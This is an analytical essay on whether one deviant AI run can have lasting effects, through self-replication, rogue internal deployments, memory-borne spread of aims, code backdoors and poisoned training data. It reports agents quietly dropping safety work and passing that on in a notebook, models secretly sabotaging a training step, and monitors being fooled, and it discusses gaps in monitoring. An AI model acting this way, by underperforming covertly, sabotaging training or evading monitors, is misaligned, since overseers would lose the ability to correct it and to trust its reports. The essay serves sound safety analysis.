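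RepliBench is more useful for showing that a model is safe than for showing that it is dangerous. A model that fails a necessary task probably cannot replicate, which gives its developer good grounds for reassurance. The rise from 5 to 60 per cent has mainly removed those grounds, since passing most of the tasks does not show how likely a model is to replicate.

Those results describe models from the summer of 2025. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, from May 2026, goes beyond separate component tasks and includes a chain of replication across machines in different parts of the world. It warns that people with few resources may soon be able to release self-replicating agents on purpose. It also considers agents that replicate on their own initiative, and notes that frontier agents have already tried to exfiltrate or replicate themselves in controlled evaluations.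 The paper argues that each generation brings replication closer to cheap, widely available hardware, where containment would be much harder.

The claim that a deviant run need succeed only once needs an important qualification, because a rogue run of a closed frontier model would first have to exfiltrate its weights or recreate them. Someone who releases an agent built on a freely downloadable model skips that step. As models improve at the later stages, preventing an outside copy depends more on the developer's protection of the weights.

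### Copies inside the data centre

A copy running on the developer's own hardware already has access to the weights, uses electricity the developer pays for, and has no identity check to pass. It mainly needs permission to start a process, or a way to start one without permission, and then it has to avoid notice.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the most direct evidence on whether current models could do this. METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, using non-public information. It concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a minimal rogue deployment, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or made one that would survive a high-priority effort to shut it down. METR defines a rogue deployment as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge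 or permission, which differs slightly from Shlegeris's definition. It expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

When faced with hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their authority to finish the task or appear to have finished it. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent taking egregious actions to gain long-term power. METR therefore suggests that an agent might start an unmonitored copy just to get more work done, with no interest in what the copy does afterwards.

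METR's findings support the argument's early premises, at least for small deployments, but are evidence that large ones would not last. Both reassuring findings assume that the company is already investigating, and a deployment too small to prompt an investigation might last for some time.

How soon a company becomes suspicious depends partly on its automated monitors. A METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR thinks the most capable models would find it very hard to evade the monitors this way, because they still rely on written reasoning for hard tasks. That protection depends on models continuing to reason in text that monitors can read.

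Shlegeris considers internal copies potentially much harder to prevent than exfiltration, since upload limits can stop the weights from leaving but don't affect a copy that stays in the developer's data centre. Once running, however, an internal copy is easier to stop, because the developer knows where the data centre is and can shut all of it down, although that would be very expensive.

### Which kind of copy would be worse

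Redwood Research ranks internal rogue deployments first among its priorities for AI control, getting useful and unsabotaged work out of AI systems second, and exfiltration third. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the list, bases the ranking on what each kind of copy could do. The worst internal copy would control a large share of the company's computing power, say a quarter, and could tamper with any program running in the data centre. Greenblatt thinks such a copy would in effect control the company's core operations. It could design weapons, plan cyberattacks or carry out AI research unmonitored, and it could falsify the safety experiments meant to detect it.

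A copy running outside supervision would have much less computing power by default, so developers with similar models would outpace it. It would also lose access to its developer's internal systems. If the developer had already published the weights, or thieves had already taken them, one more copy would add even less danger.

Greenblatt nevertheless gives several reasons why an outside copy could matter. The copy might make it impossible to pause or slow AI development, because it would carry on while everyone else stopped. If attack is much easier than defence in some area, such as cyberwarfare or biological weapons, even a poorly equipped copy might do enormous damage. It might also ally itself with a government that has plenty of computing power but failed to steal the model. For the first reason, Greenblatt might rank preventing exfiltration above getting useful work from AI systems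 if a pause of more than five years seemed likely.

His comparison is convincing for the worst cases, but one deviant run would be far from that. To grow from a small unmonitored process to a quarter of a company's computers, it would have to succeed many more times, in view of people who want those computers for their own work. Greenblatt thinks this is most plausible once AI systems do most of the company's research and humans have lost track of the details, and he calls the viability of rogue internal deployments "quite unclear". A small internal copy might have little computing power and few extra permissions, so it is not obviously worse than an outside one.

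Shlegeris also suspects that internal copies are the bigger problem, but mainly because he is optimistic about simple measures against exfiltration. His argument is about how likely each event is, whereas Greenblatt's is about how bad it would be. A developer could accept either argument without the other, but a developer with poor weight security should not rely on Shlegeris's.

### Anthropic's assessment of the two routes

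Anthropic's April 2026 assessment of Mythos Preview treats two kinds of unsupervised copy as separate risk pathways. Pathway 5 is self-exfiltration followed by autonomous operation. Pathway 6 is a persistent internal rogue deployment, meaning one that lasts more than a few days. Anthropic rates the model's overall risk as "very low". Within each pathway, it grades the factors that reduce the risk.

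| Factor that reduces the risk | Outside copy | Internal copy |
|---|---|---|
| The model is unlikely to try | Moderate | Weak |
| Monitoring of the model's work | Weak | Weak |
| The copy would probably do little harm | Moderate | Moderate |
| Security specific to the route | Weak (protection of weights, blocking of actions) | Weak (monitoring of computer use) |

These grades are more cautious than a reader might expect from the overall rating. Neither pathway has a factor graded above moderate, and the internal pathway has only one graded moderate. Several weak barriers can together give strong protection if they fail independently. For example, four barriers that each let through half of all attempts would together let through about 6 per cent. But if one misjudgement about the model undermines all four, together they protect hardly better than the best one alone.

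Anthropic argues that Mythos Preview shows no hidden goals that would lead it to copy itself outside the company's control. The first steps of an attempt would be highly suspicious, and a model would probably have to plan them in its written reasoning, where monitors could see them. If a first attempt failed, the company would add defences. If the model did get out, keeping itself running undetected would be near or beyond the limit of its abilities. Anthropic even says that catching the model attempting to escape would arguably reduce risk by more than a successful escape would increase it.

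That claim may be right for Mythos Preview, but it depends on the model being bad at surviving outside supervision. It also covers only what the model itself would do. Anthropic acknowledges that exfiltrated weights might end up on a less secure server, where criminals could steal them, and that this danger remains even if the model fails to operate on its own. The run could then have a lasting effect by leaving the weights unguarded, even if no copy of the model kept running.

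Anthropic is less confident about internal copies. It finds it at least somewhat plausible that a model would start one just to get round a permission or a usage limit, and it concedes that "even one successful launch could have serious consequences". It relies partly on the fact that a copy running for months has to evade future safeguards as well as present ones. Chips suitable for running models are also so valuable that many employees might notice unexplained use. Anthropic thinks its monitoring would probably catch at least one attempt to set up an internal copy before any such copy caused harm by another pathway. The main exception is harm that can happen quickly, such as exfiltration. An internal copy could therefore lead to an external one, which the developer could not stop by shutting down its own data centre.

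Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* disputes this assessment, finding "all the stated mitigating factors weak as currently argued" for the internal pathway. Anthropic had already graded three of the four factors as weak, so the dispute, taken at face value, is over the remaining one, Anthropic's belief that a rogue copy would be unlikely to do anything harmful.

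Anthropic's belief has some merit, because a copy has the same weights as the original. If misalignment appears only in rare contexts, a copy in an ordinary context should behave well. The run that started the copy might have deviated because of something unusual in its text, which the copy's text may not contain. Anthropic says that an incident involving an outside copy would require both an unusual trigger and something to make the newly independent model cooperate.

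However, the first run can choose what the copy reads first. It could pass on its own aims as instructions, and Redwood Research argues that a model with ambitious long-term goals would have a reason to do so, to gain more labour for those goals. A run that only wanted to finish a difficult task would probably pass on just the task. Even a copy that began with harmful instructions would then read a lot of other text, and nobody knows how long a narrow misalignment would persist through that. The danger of a copy therefore depends heavily on why the first run made it, which the slogan leaves out.

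The post also doubts that rare misalignment would meet a good opportunity only by coincidence, since a misaligned model may not try anything unless it sees one. Redwood Research does not go through Anthropic's four factors one by one, so its verdict on them is hard to assess. It largely agrees with Anthropic that Mythos Preview is not yet good enough at long-term planning and stealth to spread misalignment unnoticed, for instance by using a rogue copy to alter the memory files that other runs read. But it worries that this limit will probably disappear soon.

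Much of the case that both pathways were safe in April 2026 depended on such limits. By August, according to Axios, Anthropic had an internal model that appeared more powerful than Mythos and had no plans to release it. Not releasing a model reduces the number of runs, but the remaining runs take place inside the company, where an internal rogue deployment would begin.

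## Memory and shared records that outlive a run

A run can influence later runs by leaving something for them to read, without starting a copy of the model. The run uses no computing power once it has ended, and weeks may pass before anything it wrote has an effect.

### What carries over from one run to another

An agent can take in only a limited amount of text at once. When a long task reaches that limit, the software around the model has it write a summary, which replaces most of the older text. Mistakes can survive this process. In one of the cybersecurity test runs that the AI Security Institute examined in July 2026, an agent pursued the same unauthorised goal through several summaries, possibly because the summaries repeated a false assumption.

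Such a summary is working memory. Redwood Research's 2025 post *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* uses that term for memory that serves a single task, over a fairly short time and for the few runs that share the task. Persistent memory, which the post calls long-term memory, is any mechanism for writing information that later runs can read across many tasks, perhaps for as long as the model stays in use.

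| Record | How it reaches later runs | Can people read it? |
|---|---|---|
| Memory bank of text | Software finds relevant notes and adds them to a run's text | Yes |
| Memory bank of vectors | Software feeds stored numbers from the model's internal activity back into the model | Not directly |
| Shared code and workplace messages | Runs open them in the course of their work | Yes, though there is a great deal of it |
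| Continued training | The developer retrains the model every few days on recent code, conversations and events | The training material, but not the change in the weights |

Continued training does not always work as memory. If people decide how strongly to reinforce each piece of behaviour, a run has no intended way to pass information to later runs. To do so, it would already have to be gaming its training, perhaps together with other runs.

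Redwood Research expects developers to give models persistent memory because it is useful. An agent that looks after a large codebase for months works better if it knows why earlier runs built it as they did. Memory is then an easier route than copying the model, because a run has to defeat security measures to steal weights, but an agent with a memory has permission to write to it. The argument's third premise, that some attempts succeed, is therefore easy to satisfy if success means only that a note gets saved, but it is uncertain what later runs will do with the note.

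### How a rare aim could become a common one

Redwood Research argued in a 2025 post that persistent memory could turn a mostly aligned model into one that is misaligned nearly everywhere. It called this memetic spread, after memes in the older sense of ideas that pass from mind to mind. In 2026, it used the name deployment-time spread and described this as the most plausible near-term route to consistent adversarial misalignment, though still quite unlikely with current models.

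The argument begins with a model that behaves well on almost all inputs. On a few, it adopts an aim that goes beyond the task of that run. The 2026 post suggests that this might happen when someone gives an agent an unusually ambitious real-world task, where more computing power or influence would clearly help.

A run that cares only about finishing its task has little reason to care what other runs want, but a run with a long-term aim will end before achieving it, and so has a motive to recruit later runs. Among unauthorised aims, runs are therefore most likely to pass on the long-term ones, many of which are dangerous.

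The run then writes its aim down, and later runs read and adopt it. The aim could spread all at once or through many small changes, and a run could spread it without meaning to. Redwood Research worries more about deliberate spread. Developers will probably notice and block accidental misuse of memory, but a run that spreads its aim on purpose may try to get around whatever blocks it.

Audits before release would probably miss this, because the disposition is still rare at that point or has not yet appeared. Testers could fill a memory bank with invented notes, perhaps as many as the real one will hold, but they cannot reproduce the months of reading, rewriting and deletion that determine which notes survive.

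A model that is already misaligned after training has the harder task of behaving well in nearly every test while intending to misbehave later. A model that becomes misaligned only during deployment has no such intention to hide when auditors examine it, so Redwood Research thinks this kind of misalignment may arise at lower levels of capability.

Whether one run is enough to start the process depends on how many later runs adopt its aim. Suppose, for illustration, that each affected run leaves a note that 50 later runs read, and that 1 reader in 100 adopts the aim and writes a similar note. Each affected run then produces R = 50 × 0.01 = 0.5 new ones on average. The first run leads to 0.5 others, those lead to 0.25, and so on, for an average total of 1/(1 − R) = 2 runs, including the first.

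If 500 runs read each note, R is 5, and the number of affected runs grows fivefold at every step until readers run out or someone intervenes. The model is the same in both cases, but the developer has shared its memory more widely. Even when R is above 1, a single chain can die out by chance. If R is 2 and readers respond independently, this happens about 20 per cent of the time.

In this one setting, it is almost literally true that a deviant run need succeed only once. A single run can be enough to change the behaviour of a whole deployment when R is above 1, but almost never when R is below 1. After such a change, a failure rate that testers measured before release would be out of date, because the early runs would have changed the chances of failure in later ones.

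### An AI that objects to its treatment

Redwood Research gives an example involving AI welfare, the question of whether AI systems have interests that people should respect. In some contexts, a model realises that it dislikes part of how its developer handles AI welfare. It usually does something small and short-sighted, such as replacing meaningless filler text in its inputs with something more pleasant. Occasionally, though, it writes a prominent note in its memory bank to make later runs more inclined to improve AI welfare. It does this secretly because it expects the developer to object to the cost. The memory bank is in a form that people cannot read.

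Over time, the concern might become a lasting value strong enough to motivate the AI to take power over the developer, for instance by secretly tampering with future models' training data. Redwood Research adds that the AI's motives in this story may be justifiable.

Under the argument's premises, only the note counts as a durable step, because a run that swaps the filler text has deviated but left nothing behind. The example shows that the first run does not need a harmful aim. It takes one secret step for the sake of something that many people might also care about.

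The step from a sympathetic note to a bid for power is much less clear, and the post says only that it "might" happen eventually. Later runs could reason their way from the note to more drastic measures, or stronger versions of the note could outlast weaker ones because more runs act on them. But many runs could also read the note, agree with it and raise the matter openly with the developer. The example also depends on unreadable memory, because if the bank held ordinary text, an employee could find the note by searching for "welfare".

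### Whether deployment favours dangerous aims

Training also selects among dispositions, since it strengthens whatever earns a high score. One critic of the argument therefore reasons that if power-seeking aims arose easily and sustained themselves well, training would probably have produced them already. On this view, a model that leaves training without such aims is unlikely to pick them up from its own notes. The critic expects that, at least in the near term, the faults that spread will be ones developers already see in training, such as sloppy work and cheating on tests.

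The critic also expects selection among text notes to be weaker and more benign than selection in training. A note whose benefits take six months to appear goes through only two rounds of selection a year, while notes that help within a day go through hundreds and so should crowd out the slower ones. Text notes also have to work without changing the model's weights. The critic doubts that anyone could find a note that would turn a current model into a schemer, even by deliberately searching for one.

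Defenders reply that a dangerous aim need not be easy to reach, because it might come from one very ambitious task or from a model's reflection on what it wants. Deployment also gives a run more reason to think ahead, because later runs will take over its project, whereas in training its work normally vanishes when the episode ends. If developers keep training models during deployment, strong selection also returns.

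The critic has the better case when memory is text and the weights are fixed. The defenders explain how a long-term aim might arise, but they give less reason to think that a written note could carry it into runs that would otherwise behave well. But the critic concedes that good behaviour in training is weaker evidence if the developer worked hard to prevent scheming in training and did nothing about it in deployment. Neither side can say much about forms of memory that nobody has built yet.

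### Cases and tests so far

In 2025 Redwood Research called the risk speculative and knew of no clear example. By 2026 it cited one involving Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X. Odd traits spread during the deployment until, for a period, Grok often called itself "MechaHitler". Redwood Research treats this as a case of spread through the internet, where a model can read posts that earlier runs wrote.

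The episode fits the argument only in part. Runs that all read the same hostile posts by human users would behave alike even if no run had influenced another, and a shared cause of that kind is not spread. Nor is there any sign of a long-term aim or of concealment, since Grok was posting in public. The case is better evidence that a deployed model's character can shift quickly than that misaligned runs recruit others. (The 2026 post mentions that Ryan Greenblatt has sometimes seen milder versions of the same thing in his work with Claude.)

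Anthropic's August 2026 report contains a closer match. According to *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), a commentary from outside the company, Anthropic had several Claude agents look for training data that seems harmless to a monitor but would make a model misaligned. The agents shared a notebook and submitted their datasets to an automated scoring system. Researchers rarely dealt with the agents directly and followed the work through scores, datasets and summaries.

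One agent wrote in its reasoning that the task amounted to optimising data to get past safety monitoring. It recognised that this was legitimate research in a controlled setting, but decided to stop looking for new techniques and only polish existing ones. It recorded the decision in the notebook, and later agents did the same. The scores continued to look normal. After three days someone noticed that progress was slower than expected, read the notebook, and found that the partial refusal had spread to several agents.

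As far as this account shows, the behavior had not spread to all the agents, and they had not refused the whole task. thezvi likewise reports that Anthropic classes the episode as "partial refusals on safety work". He doubts it was an alignment failure, because Anthropic had asked for new ways to make models misaligned and he thinks a model might reasonably hesitate to help with that. But he agrees that it should refuse openly instead of quietly doing less.

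The runs were still deviant by the definition used here, because they dropped part of an authorised task without telling anyone in charge. They also went through most of Redwood Research's steps. One run formed an aim of its own and recorded it in an entry that was not hidden or encoded. Later runs adopted the aim, and the main measure of their work showed no sign of a problem.

The case is limited evidence for two reasons. First, the agents shared the same weights and the same uncomfortable task, so some might have held back without seeing the notebook. Measuring the entry's effect would require a comparison group with separate notebooks. Second, the scruple that spread concerned one task and would be irrelevant to a run with different work. This is closer to the critic's prediction than to Redwood Research's, because a habit of doing less needs no plan and is easy for later runs to copy.

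According to the commentary, Anthropic was mainly concerned about the future. A model had held back effort on safety research without people noticing at once, and passed that on to others. Such an episode would be harder to untangle if people were less involved in the research, or if agents stopped writing down their reasons.

Researchers have also begun to test the adoption step on its own. They take the record of a run in which a model has started to misbehave, cut it off just after the misbehaviour becomes visible, and give it to another model as if it were that model's own work so far. They then check whether the second model continues the misbehaviour and whether it reports what has already happened. The AI Security Institute has built a version about sabotage of research, set in realistic codebases. It also checks for mismatches between a model's reasoning and its actions, and for signs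 that the model has recognised the planted history.

Early results suggest that frontier models sometimes continue the misbehaviour. The design is deliberately severe. A model that finds a half-finished act of sabotage in its own history is under more pressure to continue than one that finds a note in a file, so a high rate would overstate the danger from ordinary notes. But a model that recognises the history as planted may behave better than it would in real use. Researchers also plan tests that would pass the misbehaviour on through summaries, memory files, shared code, messages between agents and web pages. These would come closer to estimating R, but they would not measure how often a run writes such a note unprompted.

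### Whether people would notice the spread

Anthropic's April 2026 assessment of Mythos Preview responds to the worry about spread between runs, a subject that also had a section in the company's February report. The response concerns two things that a misaligned run might want to share widely. One is the unusual text that made it misaligned, and the other is a complex plan, such as a series of steps for different runs to take and signals for coordinating them.

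Suppose a run of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, comes across information that triggers context-dependent misalignment. It could try to pass its new aims to other sessions by editing code, sending internal messages or asking users to post something for it. Either automated monitors or employees doing their work read the text in all of these channels. Anthropic thinks a human operator or researcher would probably come across a large piece of such information if it reached hundreds of runs over a few days.

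Anthropic also expects the model's first attempt to go badly, because the message might attract attention without spreading, or might cause misalignment that is easy to spot. The model could disguise its text, but Anthropic saw no sign of encoded reasoning in Mythos Preview's training, and recent models often struggle to write complex ciphers that a monitor could not decode.

A message that many runs read is more likely to be noticed, which helps Anthropic. If each run that reads it has an independent 1 per cent chance of bringing it to someone's attention, the chance that someone notices is about 5 per cent with five runs and 95 per cent with 300. If the chance per run is only 0.1 per cent, the figure for 300 runs falls to 26 per cent, so this advantage depends heavily on how well people and monitors recognise what they see.

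The notebook episode is a fair test of Anthropic's argument. The notebook was readable text, and people found the problem within a few days, much as we would expect if the argument is right. But they found it because the work was slow, not because a monitor had flagged the entry. If the agents had been adding something harmful without losing speed, the notebook might have gone unread for longer. The problem also never spread to anywhere near hundreds of runs, the scale at which Anthropic claims that detection is likely.

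Relying on that scale is the argument's main gap for concentrated failures, because a note doesn't have to reach hundreds of runs if a single run with broad permissions can read it and do the damage. Anthropic's claim covers only attacks that take days and harm that people can repair, so it doesn't cover a note that leads one later run to do something quick and irreversible.

A plan for many runs also has to be long, because it must explain what each run should do, and a long, strange document is easy to recognise. But the decision in the notebook could fit in a sentence. A short instruction to skip a check, with a plausible reason attached, looks like thousands of ordinary notes that engineers leave for one another. Redwood Research also raises the possibility that a model might pick up a tendency from text in which no reader can see it. It considers this a minor and speculative worry for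 current models, because any serious misbehaviour that resulted would probably be visible even if its cause was not.

The argument also requires someone to watch the channel. thezvi quotes Anthropic's description of its monitoring in August 2026. One automated monitor read what the model wrote for most internal users. Another also read the text the model was given, but only for a quarter of the potentially impactful actions in the most common coding tools. Researchers then reviewed around 50 suspicious cases a week by hand. A note that a run reads is part of the text it is given, so the first monitor would read the note only when a run wrote or repeated it.

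Sampling a quarter of the traffic is ample for a note that reaches 300 runs, because about 75 of them would go to the second monitor if all were within its scope. But if the note reaches only one run, there is a 75 per cent chance that this monitor never checks the run that reads it. Some internal use had no monitoring, though Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company has since extended monitoring to most other internal use of frontier agents.

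Fewer safeguards apply outside the company. Anthropic accepts that agents could exchange plans on the open internet with less oversight, and rated that risk low partly because few customers had Mythos Preview. In both the AI Security Institute's incident and the attack on Hugging Face, agents used public websites to coordinate across separate runs. Anthropic argues that the kinds of harm it studies would require the misalignment to return to a company's internal systems, where monitoring applies again. That monitoring protects Anthropic better than it protects the owners of other systems the agents can reach.

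The argument's central premise is that people can read what passes between runs, so storing memory as vectors instead of text would undermine it most directly. Keeping memory in text would preserve the premise, though Redwood Research warns that this may put a developer at a competitive disadvantage. A rogue internal deployment could also bypass the usual channels by altering the memory files or instructions that other runs receive.

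Redwood Research accepts that Mythos Preview lacks the planning and stealth for this, but complains that the rest of the April assessment ignores the problem. The sections on overall alignment and overall risk treat the model's motives at the start of deployment as a guide to its motives throughout. Redwood Research wants a separate risk pathway for spread and an explicit judgement about how stable those motives are. It found no discussion of spread in the documents that Google DeepMind, xAI, OpenAI and Meta had published about their recent models.

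It also doubts that Anthropic could rely on the absence of spread in earlier deployments to conclude that the next one probably won't show any either. Each new model is more capable than the last, and the premise that earlier deployments showed no spread may not stay true. The notebook episode already makes that premise hard to defend if harmless spread counts.

Several countermeasures in the 2025 post work by reducing the number of runs that each note can reach. A developer can keep separate memory banks, give some runs no memory, or delete old notes at intervals. In the illustration above, splitting one memory bank among ten groups of runs would cut the readers of each note from 500 to 50 and R from 5 to 0.5. The drawback is that useful notes would also reach a tenth as many runs.

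Developers can also look for the spread itself by repeating their audits during deployment or watching for notes that runs consult unusually often. They can also ask the model whether its memory contains anything suspicious. This should work early on, while most runs are still aligned, but it may fail later because a run that adopts an aim after reading about it has a reason not to report it. Redwood Research therefore suggests using a copy of the model without access to the memory as a monitor. This copy can't pick up an aim from the notes, but it may lack the context to tell that an action is wrong.

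## Code and training data left behind by a run

A note in a memory bank has an effect only if a later run reads it and goes along with it. Changes to code and training data don't depend on a later run's cooperation, because a computer executes whatever program someone starts and a model learns from the examples it gets. Even if a run ends minutes after making such a change, engineers carry the change forward through their ordinary work of installing software and training new models.

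Such a change may also fall within the run's normal permissions, since an agent whose job is to write code or prepare training data already has access to what it would need to alter. Redwood Research classifies secret tampering with the next generation of models as sabotage of work rather than rogue deployment because an agent can do it without breaking the company's security rules.

### What has to happen after the run ends

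A hidden weakness is a flaw in software that lets someone get past its protections later. It is called a backdoor if its author put it there on purpose. It causes harm only if the flawed code passes review, enters a working system, and stays there until someone exploits it. A criminal or a later AI run could do so, but the later run would have to be deviant too. If misalignment is rare, most runs that came across the weakness would ignore it or report it.

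A program that acts by itself can do harm without a second deviant run. Once started, it follows its instructions, such as deleting files on a certain date. Unlike a running copy of the model, it can't work out a new plan when something blocks it, but it needs no special hardware.

Altered training data must pass the most steps before it has an effect. It must stay in the dataset until a developer trains a model on it, and there must be enough of it to change what the model learns. That change must then survive the rest of training and the audits before release. If it affects the new model only on certain inputs, those inputs must also occur in real use. But a change that passes these steps is present in every run of the new model.

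A change is more likely to last if it lies dormant. If engineers had a 5 per cent chance each month of removing a hidden weakness, perhaps by accident while rewriting nearby code, it would have a 54 per cent chance of lasting a year and a 16 per cent chance of lasting three. An outside copy of the model with a 1 per cent chance of discovery each day had only a 3 per cent chance of lasting a year. Both rates are invented, but there is reason to expect a difference, because a running copy constantly needs computers and money, while idle code gives nobody a new reason to look at it.

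### Decisive acts that do no immediate harm

A decisive act, meaning one that will lead to serious harm unless somebody intervenes, can still do no harm for months. A reader's comment on Redwood Research's post about threats mentions both a bad batch of training data and catastrophically insecure code that rarely runs.

Defenders can prevent immediate harm only by blocking the action itself, but they have more chances to prevent harm that comes through altered training data. A developer that fails to catch a run altering a dataset can still find the alteration before training starts, or find the misbehaviour in the new model before relying on it.

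Extra time helps only if people use it for different checks. Suppose the data sits for eight weeks and each weekly check has a 20 per cent chance of finding the alteration. If each check looks for something different and the chances are independent, the eight checks together have an 83 per cent chance of finding it. Running the same filter over the same files eight times leaves the chance at 20 per cent.

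Defenders may have even longer to find insecure code that rarely runs, but they also have less reason to look for it. Engineers find many faults because something breaks, which seldom happens with code that seldom runs. There is an obvious time to inspect a dataset, just before training begins, but no equivalent deadline for inspecting old code in a large system.

### Anthropic's pathways 3 and 4

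Anthropic's pilot report (2025) lists code backdoors and poisoned training data as pathways 3 and 4, and Anthropic has kept that numbering since. It regards the pathways as steps that create the conditions for later harm. The table shows the grades Anthropic gave its reasons for thinking each pathway unlikely to cause major harm, taken from its February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6 and its April assessment of Mythos Preview.

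| Reason for reassurance | February 2026 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Code backdoors: the model is unlikely to try | Moderate | Moderate |
| Code backdoors: monitoring and code review | Moderate | Moderate |
| Code backdoors: ordinary security tools | Moderate | Moderate |
| Poisoned data: the model is unlikely to try | Strong | Moderate |
| Poisoned data: review of the data | Moderate | Weak |
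| Poisoned data: better safeguards in future | Weak | Weak |

In pathway 3, a model plants backdoors that later AI models can find fairly easily but people can't. Large systems already contain accidental flaws, so a planted one matters only if it adds a lot to them. Later models that were vastly better than people at finding flaws would gain little from a planted one, because they could use the accidental ones. The danger is therefore greatest from later models that are better than people at finding flaws, but not vastly better.

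Anthropic argues that Mythos Preview has no consistent goals that would lead to many attempts. A run misaligned only because of an unusual context would probably not act skilfully and subtly in the right place, and the model did nothing like this when testers staged opportunities involving important internal code. Code that affects security also gets more consistent review than early research code, and limits on network traffic would make a backdoor harder to use.

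Anthropic adds that catching a fairly low percentage of attempts would probably be enough. This is the weakest step in the argument, because it assumes that a useful backdoor takes many attempts. If one well-placed weakness is enough, a monitor that catches a tenth of attempts will miss it nine times in ten. Anthropic says that success would probably require "significant strategic thinking and/or many attempts". The "or" matters because a model that plans better needs fewer attempts.

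Anthropic thinks that any vulnerability Mythos Preview left behind would most likely be a side effect of getting round a technical obstacle. Anthropic has no evidence that the model would hide such a change, so reviewers would have a good chance of finding it. This possibility still strengthens the argument's second premise, which looked weak because agents that break rules to finish a task seldom try to leave anything behind. A run that weakens a system's security to get round an obstacle may leave it weakened even if the run has no aim beyond finishing the task.

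By August 2026, Anthropic was saying of pathway 3 that mitigation "should be possible" and that it would invest the necessary resources if required. thezvi quotes this, asks what would count as "required", and wants a commitment in advance. That is reasonable, because a well-hidden backdoor would not alert the company that it needed to invest. He also infers from the August report that most of the company's internal code reviews now rely on Claude Opus 4.8 rather than people. If he is right, the protection against backdoors planted by one Claude model depends largely on another, and the two may share blind spots.

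In pathway 4, a model that writes or edits training data causes its successor to pursue a misaligned aim in certain circumstances. According to Anthropic, a model trying to make its successor broadly misaligned would have to poison enough data to change the successor's motives, while avoiding any single example that revealed the plan and keeping the total amount of suspicious material too small to prompt an investigation.

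Its main reassurance is that poisoning a successor would take more data than a single transcript can contain, so one isolated deviant run would not be enough. (In February, Anthropic had written "much more".) The exception would be a run that also influenced many others, for instance by changing the instructions in a widely used internal tool. If this is right, a deviant run would usually have to succeed many times to poison a successor.

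However, a run can also write a program that generates data, and the length of a transcript limits only what the run writes out itself. Anthropic accepts that poisoned data is much easier to create when the aim is narrow, context-dependent misalignment, but expects the difficulty to be writing the code without alerting a monitor. Narrow misalignment would also need a trigger that occurs after release but that auditors never happen to use, which may be hard to arrange.

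Anthropic rates its review of the data as a weak protection. Automatic filters cover much but not all of the training data, and staff regularly spot-check the data by hand. Filtering is usually less strict for data that trains automated monitors. A monitor trained on poisoned data would do no damage itself, but it could miss damage done by every model it watched. The other weak protection is that poisoned data prepared today would have to get past future audits, which Anthropic expects to improve, especially through tools that compare the inner workings of two models or trace a behaviour back to the data that produced it.

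Anthropic excludes a more ordinary route from pathway 4. When a developer trains a new model on an older model's everyday output, the older model's traits often carry over. This can happen without a deviant run, so the slogan doesn't cover it, though the effect can last just as long.

### Code that reached real computers

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes the closest real case. In six test runs, Claude models broke into the systems of three organisations. The testers had asked the models to attack a fictional target and told them they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. According to Anthropic, none of the models deliberately tried to get out, although the headline of Chan (2026), *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage*, suggests an escape.

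In one run, Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry where programmers download Python software. PyPI's security systems removed it after about an hour, but by then it had run on 15 real systems. One of these belonged to a security company, and the model used login details taken from it to reach more of the company's systems. The model did not know the company existed when it published the package, and how far the code spread depended on who downloaded it.

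The public copy of the package was therefore short-lived, but the login details could have kept working until somebody changed them. In a separate incident, four runs of Claude Opus 4.7 obtained login details and access to a database with several hundred rows of a company's real data. The earliest incidents date from April, but Anthropic didn't find any of the three until late July, during a review prompted by the attack on Hugging Face. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had been in touch with by the time of the disclosure had noticed nothing. Some of the access may have stayed open for around three months, though Anthropic doesn't report that anyone used it again after the runs ended.

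Six of the 141,006 runs Anthropic reviewed is a rate of about 1 in 23,500. Anthropic says only that Claude could have obtained internet access in the reviewed runs, though thezvi writes as if all of them had open access. The rate may therefore be higher among runs with a working connection.

These incidents are better evidence about whether a run's effects last than about whether a run deviates. Anthropic considers them closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, because the models were doing their assigned task under a false belief about their surroundings. Early in its run, Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing the package would be a real attack if the internet was real, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation. This is closer to a mistake than to deviance, although Anthropic says the lengths the model went to fell short of ideal behaviour. Opus 4.7's conduct is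 harder to excuse, because in all four of its runs it recognised that the system was real and carried on. In two of them, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of interference with training. An AI agent works on a fictional research project at an AI company, and the team plans a training step that the agent has objected to on welfare grounds. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly altered the work in 11 of 20 runs and interfered openly in eight more. Kimi K2.6 made a secret change in one of its 20 runs. The other ten models made no secret changes in 200 runs, though they often interfered openly.

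In the run that Lynch and colleagues describe most fully, Gemini's change had no effect until a training job started that night. The job ran for three hours and reported success, but the planned step left the model effectively unchanged. Gemini admitted what it had done only when the project leader asked direct questions. Without those questions, the team would have released the model believing it had received the approved training.

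One run was therefore enough to change what a later model learned. But the change only cancelled a lesson, which is much easier than giving a new model an aim. The researchers had searched for scenarios that produce failures, and Gemini remarked in 12 of its 20 runs that the situation might be a test. With so few runs, its true rate of secret sabotage in this scenario could be anywhere from about 34 to 74 per cent. For each of the ten models that showed none in 20 runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 15 per cent.

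### The XZ Utils backdoor

A human precedent shows that a durable backdoor can take years of work. Most versions of the Linux operating system include XZ Utils, a free data-compression tool. Starting in 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan contributed improvements, gradually won the trust of its volunteer maintainer, and became a co-maintainer. In February and March 2024, Jia Tan released two versions containing a backdoor that could have given its author remote control of affected computers.

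Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that logins on a test system were taking about half a second longer than they should. He traced the delay to the backdoor and announced it on 29 March 2024. The affected versions had reached mainly test and fast-updating editions of Linux, and the stable editions that most servers run had not yet adopted them.

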